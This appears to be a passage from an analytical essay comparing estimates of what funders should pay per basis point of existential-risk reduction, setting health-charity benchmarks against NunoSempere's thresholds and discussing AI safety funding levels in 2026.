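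On these figures, reducing the risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion and costs up to $40 billion. A philanthropist would get poor value at that price. A one-basis-point reduction prevents at least 500,000 expected deaths worldwide, so the cost could be as high as $80,000 per life saved, 16 times what the best health charities need. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the package's effect, which would lower the cost to $16,000 per life. A government can reasonably pay either price, because it already spends far more per life on road safety.

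The assumed effect is the weakest part of the calculation. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds that fit the current evidence, and suggest that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This states their judgment clearly but doesn't show that it is right.

A basis point of catastrophic risk also differs from a basis point of existential risk. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war in the next 100 years and a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by nuclear war. If a grant lowers both risks in proportion, reducing the chance of war by one basis point reduces the chance of existential catastrophe by only a fiftieth of a basis point.

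The test is also little help in deciding which parts of the package to fund. Biological defences account for about 94% of the costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise, and AI safety and governance for 3%. The AI work could be far more or less cost-effective than the rest without changing whether the package as a whole passes.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) values a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a one-basis-point risk of death is worth $1,000 to each person, or about $330 billion for the US population. This is five times Shulman and Thornley's figure because Jones values each life more highly, assumes that everyone dies, and, in this simple form of the calculation, does not discount for delay.

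Jones concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year (about $280 billion in the United States) on AI risk is justified in most of the scenarios considered. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* infers from Jones's analysis that the funding gap is more than a thousandfold ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude). One reader replied that the argument also needs an estimate of how much risk each dollar removes. Jones's model includes one, but it is an assumption. A high value for safety shows that society should look hard for ways to buy it, but doesn't show that the next grant is a good one.

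Shulman and Thornley also warn against combining benefit estimates that count all future generations with the price per life that governments use for road safety. Almost any project would pass that test, and most voters would reject the resulting budget.

### Matching the best health grants

One basis point of extinction risk for 8 billion people is 800,000 expected deaths. If a health charity can save a life for $5,000, saving 800,000 lives would cost $4 billion. A funder that counts only people alive today should therefore prefer a risk grant to a health grant if the risk grant costs less than $4 billion per basis point.

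That price rises in proportion to the bar for health spending. Suppose each death means losing 30 years of healthy life, so a basis point of risk equals an expected loss of 24 million healthy years. The matching price is $1.2 billion at Open Philanthropy's 2023 bar of about $50 per DALY, and it doubles to $2.4 billion at its successor's current bar of $100, even if the risk projects are unchanged.

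Beliefs about AI also affect the matching price. Hazem reduced the value of health donations because AI might soon make poor countries rich enough not to need them, or cause a catastrophe that cuts short the lives the donations save. With these adjustments, a life that costs $4,000 to save effectively costs about $5,400, which raises the matching price from $3.2 billion to $4.3 billion. Hazem later found that one source for the timing of AI did not exist, so the size of the adjustment is unreliable, but the reasoning still applies.

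Counting future people raises the price much more. In 2021, a forum user called Khorton calculated a price of $3.5 billion by counting 7 billion people at $5,000 each. NunoSempere's estimate at the time was at least $70 billion, because he counted the same amount every year into the future, discounted by 5% a year, which multiplies Khorton's total by 20.

The best-known price of this kind is an estimate of $200 trillion per world saved, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy gave in an interview. Dividing by 10,000 gives $20 billion per basis point. The estimate was deliberately conservative and covered research to speed up responses to new pathogens. Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether work on the long-term future could absorb a very large budget and still do more good than health grants.

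At $20 billion per basis point of risk reduction, saving people alive today costs $25,000 per life, so health grants are more cost-effective if only those people count. Risk reduction is more cost-effective only if preserving future generations is worth more than four times as much as saving everyone now alive. Many people who worry about existential risk believe it is, but that doesn't make $20 billion a reasonable price for a grant. Cotra thought work on AI risk was more cost-effective than that.

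### The cheapest reduction on offer

The $20 billion figure puzzled Linch Zhang, later of the Long-Term Future Fund, because it was so far from what Zhang thought money could buy. In November 2021 Zhang had asked readers of an online forum how much donors should pay per basis point, and offered a scale:

| Price per basis point | Zhang's view in 2021 |
|---|---|
| $100 million | Fund, if the estimate is robust |
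| $300 million | Probably fund if the grant is urgent, otherwise study it first |
| $1 billion | Lean against funding now, but pay for research and early work |
| Far above $10 billion | Do not fund |

Zhang reached the lower figure by working backwards from the likely effect of one project that donors had recently come to see as worth funding. Zhang called these numbers fragile and added in 2022 that the true price was more likely to be higher than lower.

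Other people estimated the same price in different ways. One estimated that existential risk would rise from 10% to 10.13% if donors lost $2 billion of their $50 billion, which implies $154 million per basis point. Another started at $50 million, then imagined cutting existing projects to pay for a one-basis-point reduction in risk elsewhere. Giving up $100 million of grants for that reduction seemed clearly wrong to this person, who halved the initial estimate to $25 million. Asking about a loss is a useful check because it makes funders consider what they would give up.

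Estimates for whole fields vary even more. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* gives an annual cost of $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion for lowering extinction risk by one basis point. At the low end, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* estimates that a median AI safety professional lowers existential risk by 31 in a million, or about a third of a basis point. If a career costs $2 million, that is about $6.5 million per basis point. A simpler version of the model, in which each new person contributes equally, gives 10 in a million, or $20 million per basis point.

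The choice of price can decide whether a project gets funded. Besides the protective suit, Buhl estimated the cost of preparing to scale up food production quickly in a nuclear winter, at about $260 million per basis point. That would have met the rough bar of $500 million that Buhl was using at Rethink Priorities, but would fail a bar of $100 million.

The table sorts the main prices by the question they answer.

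| Source | Price per basis point | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, US population only | $330 billion | Value to society |
| Shulman and Thornley, US population only | $65 billion (catastrophic risk) | Value to society |
| NunoSempere, 2021 answer | At least $70 billion | Matching health grants, with future people |
| Cotra | $20 billion | Matching health grants, with future people |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | Matching health grants, present people only |
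| Rethink Priorities | $667 million | Ten times as good as malaria nets |
| Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | Cheapest reduction on offer |

### NunoSempere's thresholds

In July 2026, NunoSempere published three thresholds from work written some years earlier for the charity evaluator SoGive. They are a low price at which funders should be eager to give, a benchmark based on AI safety research, and a price above which funders should refuse.

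The low price is what donors could pay if they used all their money to remove all the risk:

**Low price = capital available for reducing existential risk ÷ total existential risk in basis points**

NunoSempere assumed capital of $3 billion to $15 billion and a risk of 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. With $6.7 billion and a 14.5% risk, near the middle of both ranges on a log scale, the price is about $4.6 million. The full model gave a median of $4.2 million and a mean of $5.4 million, the headline figure.

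The calculation doesn't assume that anyone can eliminate existential risk at this price. If every available project costs more, the donors will spend all their money before they eliminate the risk, but they should still buy the cheapest reductions they can find. A project that costs more than this price may therefore still deserve a grant.

The capital estimate is probably out of date. It was based on about $10 billion at Open Philanthropy, only part of it for existential risk, plus an allowance for some other donors. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, lists funders who together expect to give about $1.8 billion that year. Some of that money is counted twice, and the $1 billion entry for Coefficient Giving matches what that funder expects to spend on all catastrophic risks. If the funders' capital earns 5% a year, giving $1.8 billion a year implies capital of about $22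 billion if they mean to spend it evenly over 20 years, but only about $8 billion, which is within the original range, if they mean to spend it over five.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away shares that were worth $112 billion at the IPO price in November 2026, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). A month earlier, the shares were worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price. The company's filing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, as reported in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The founders have not said that all of the money will go to reducing existential risk, so the last row below is an extreme case.

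| Capital for existential risk | Price if the risk is 7% | 15% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | $14 million | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| $22 billion | $31 million | $15 million | $7.3 million |
| $134 billion, including the whole pledge | $191 million | $89 million | $45 million |

With a 15% risk and more than about $40 billion, the low price rises above the $27 million median of the research benchmark. A funder following the rules would then be eager to make grants that looked worse than ordinary safety research. NunoSempere warned that the threshold stops being valid once donors have more than enough money to solve the whole problem. But it becomes misleading earlier, as soon as it exceeds the price of something else the funder could buy.

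### The research benchmark

NunoSempere's benchmark is the top-down estimate for AI safety described earlier, which divides the community's total cost by the risk it has removed. A funder should choose AI safety research over any project that costs more per basis point. The estimate's median is $27 million per basis point, but its mean is about $94 billion, roughly 3,500 times as high.

The mean is so high because the model divides by the amount of risk removed, which is almost zero in a few simulations. For example, if 999 simulations give $27 million and one gives $94 trillion, the average is about $94 billion. In that one simulation, the research achieved practically nothing, so a funder who had spent $5 million on it would have lost only that $5 million.

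A funder with a fixed budget should instead use the model's mean risk removed per dollar, which is 0.136 basis points per $1 million, or about $7.4 million per basis point. The pandemic equipment in the earlier invented example costs $33 million per basis point. That figure is also based on an expected reduction, so it should be compared with the mean. On that comparison, the equipment is more than four times as expensive as the benchmark, although it looks only slightly worse than the benchmark's median.

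The benchmark's cost input of $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year also looks low for 2026. The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $550 million, and Hazem counted about 1,100 people in the field, which works out to $500,000 per person. Some of the money pays for computing and other costs, and the count surely misses some people. But if $500,000 were right, the median would rise to about $130 million per basis point.

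SoGive also doubted the inputs. It suspected that the cost per person could be higher than NunoSempere assumed, which would raise the price per unit of risk. But it also suspected that the community might have removed more risk, with fewer people and shorter careers, all of which would lower the price. The benchmark could therefore be too high or too low by a large factor.

### The ceiling

For the ceiling, NunoSempere imagined the largest effort that humanity could plausibly make against an existential threat. It would employ 10 million to 100 million people at $20,000 to $200,000 a year for 5 to 50 years, and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. At the geometric midpoints of these ranges, about 32 million people earn $63,000 a year for 16 years, at a total cost of about $32 trillion. Dividing by the 10,000 basis points in 100% gives roughly $3.2 billion per basis point, which matches the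 model's median.

This is close to the $4 billion that would match health grants, but only by coincidence, since the two calculations share no inputs. The ceiling also depends heavily on assuming that catastrophe was otherwise certain. If the same effort removed a 15% risk, it would cost about $21 billion per basis point.

NunoSempere accepts that a limit on what humanity would pay doesn't strictly apply to a small group of donors, who may care more about the future, but argues that a project above the limit couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world paid for more of it, which suggests the project is grossly inefficient. Exceeding the limit is a fair warning sign, though a small grant can be useful even if the world couldn't scale it up.

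The ceiling rules out few grants. A $5 million grant fails only if it lowers existential risk by less than about one in 6 million. Few applicants would claim so small an effect, and a funder could hardly distinguish it from one ten times larger. The ceiling is most useful against expensive projects that promise a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

### The search for a reference grant

Global health funders can avoid some of these problems because they have a reference grant. GiveWell compares programmes with giving cash to very poor people through charities such as GiveDirectly. Researchers have measured what recipients do with the money, and cash programmes can absorb far more funding before their returns fall much. They still have practical limits, because recipients need mobile phones. Pollard reports that GiveDirectly therefore spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for phones that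 cost about $15 each.

A reference grant for existential risk would need similar qualities. NunoSempere proposed paying talented students to do technical safety research, as MATS does, because such programmes can grow and seem unlikely to raise the risk. But nobody has measured how much risk they remove, and some critics think safety research has done harm. NunoSempere also noted that the benchmark would become useless if a new billionaire paid for all the plausible research. The bulletin lists the OpenAI Foundation as giving nothing to AI safety in 2025 and forecasts that it will give $250 million in 2026, so the reference grant may also change quickly.

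NunoSempere had first hoped to use the Long-Term Future Fund as the bar, but its returns fell too steeply as it received more money. A few successful bets could also make one year's grants worth 100 times another's. Since much of the fund's money went to AI safety research anyway, it was simpler to estimate the value of that research directly. The fund's closure in 2026 is another reason not to use it, since donors can no longer give to it instead of making a different grant.

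Pandemic respirators meet some of the requirements better. The plan to stockpile 30 million of them for less than $500 million implies a cost of under $17 each, and a laboratory can test how well they filter air. A funder could rate another biosecurity grant as twice or half as good as spending the same money on respirators. But to compare respirators with AI safety research, the funder would still need to estimate how large each risk is.

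A bar based on existing grants also inherits any mistakes in valuing them. Suppose a funder believes its weakest grant removes risk at $100 million per basis point, but the true price is $1 billion. If the funder correctly estimates that a new project would cost $500 million per basis point, it will reject the project, even though the project would remove twice as much risk per dollar as the grant that set the bar.

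If a mistake inflates the estimates for two grants by the same factor, it doesn't change which one ranks higher. Two grants for AI safety research may both look ten times too good because the funder has overestimated the risk from AI, but their order stays the same. The error matters when the funder compares one of them with pandemic equipment, because it doesn't affect that estimate.

Prices can spread from one estimate to another in the same way. One person derived a private list of prices from Zhang's answer. A charity evaluator later used the median of Zhang's and other people's answers, about £750 million per basis point, as a tentative standard. Another respondent had assumed that the Long-Term Future Fund was 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as a global health fund and worked backwards to a price between $34 million and $340 million, but warned that this was the wrong method. Zhang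 worried that people would end up basing large decisions on the original guesses. If several published prices are close together, a funder should check how many of the people who produced them had seen one another's numbers.
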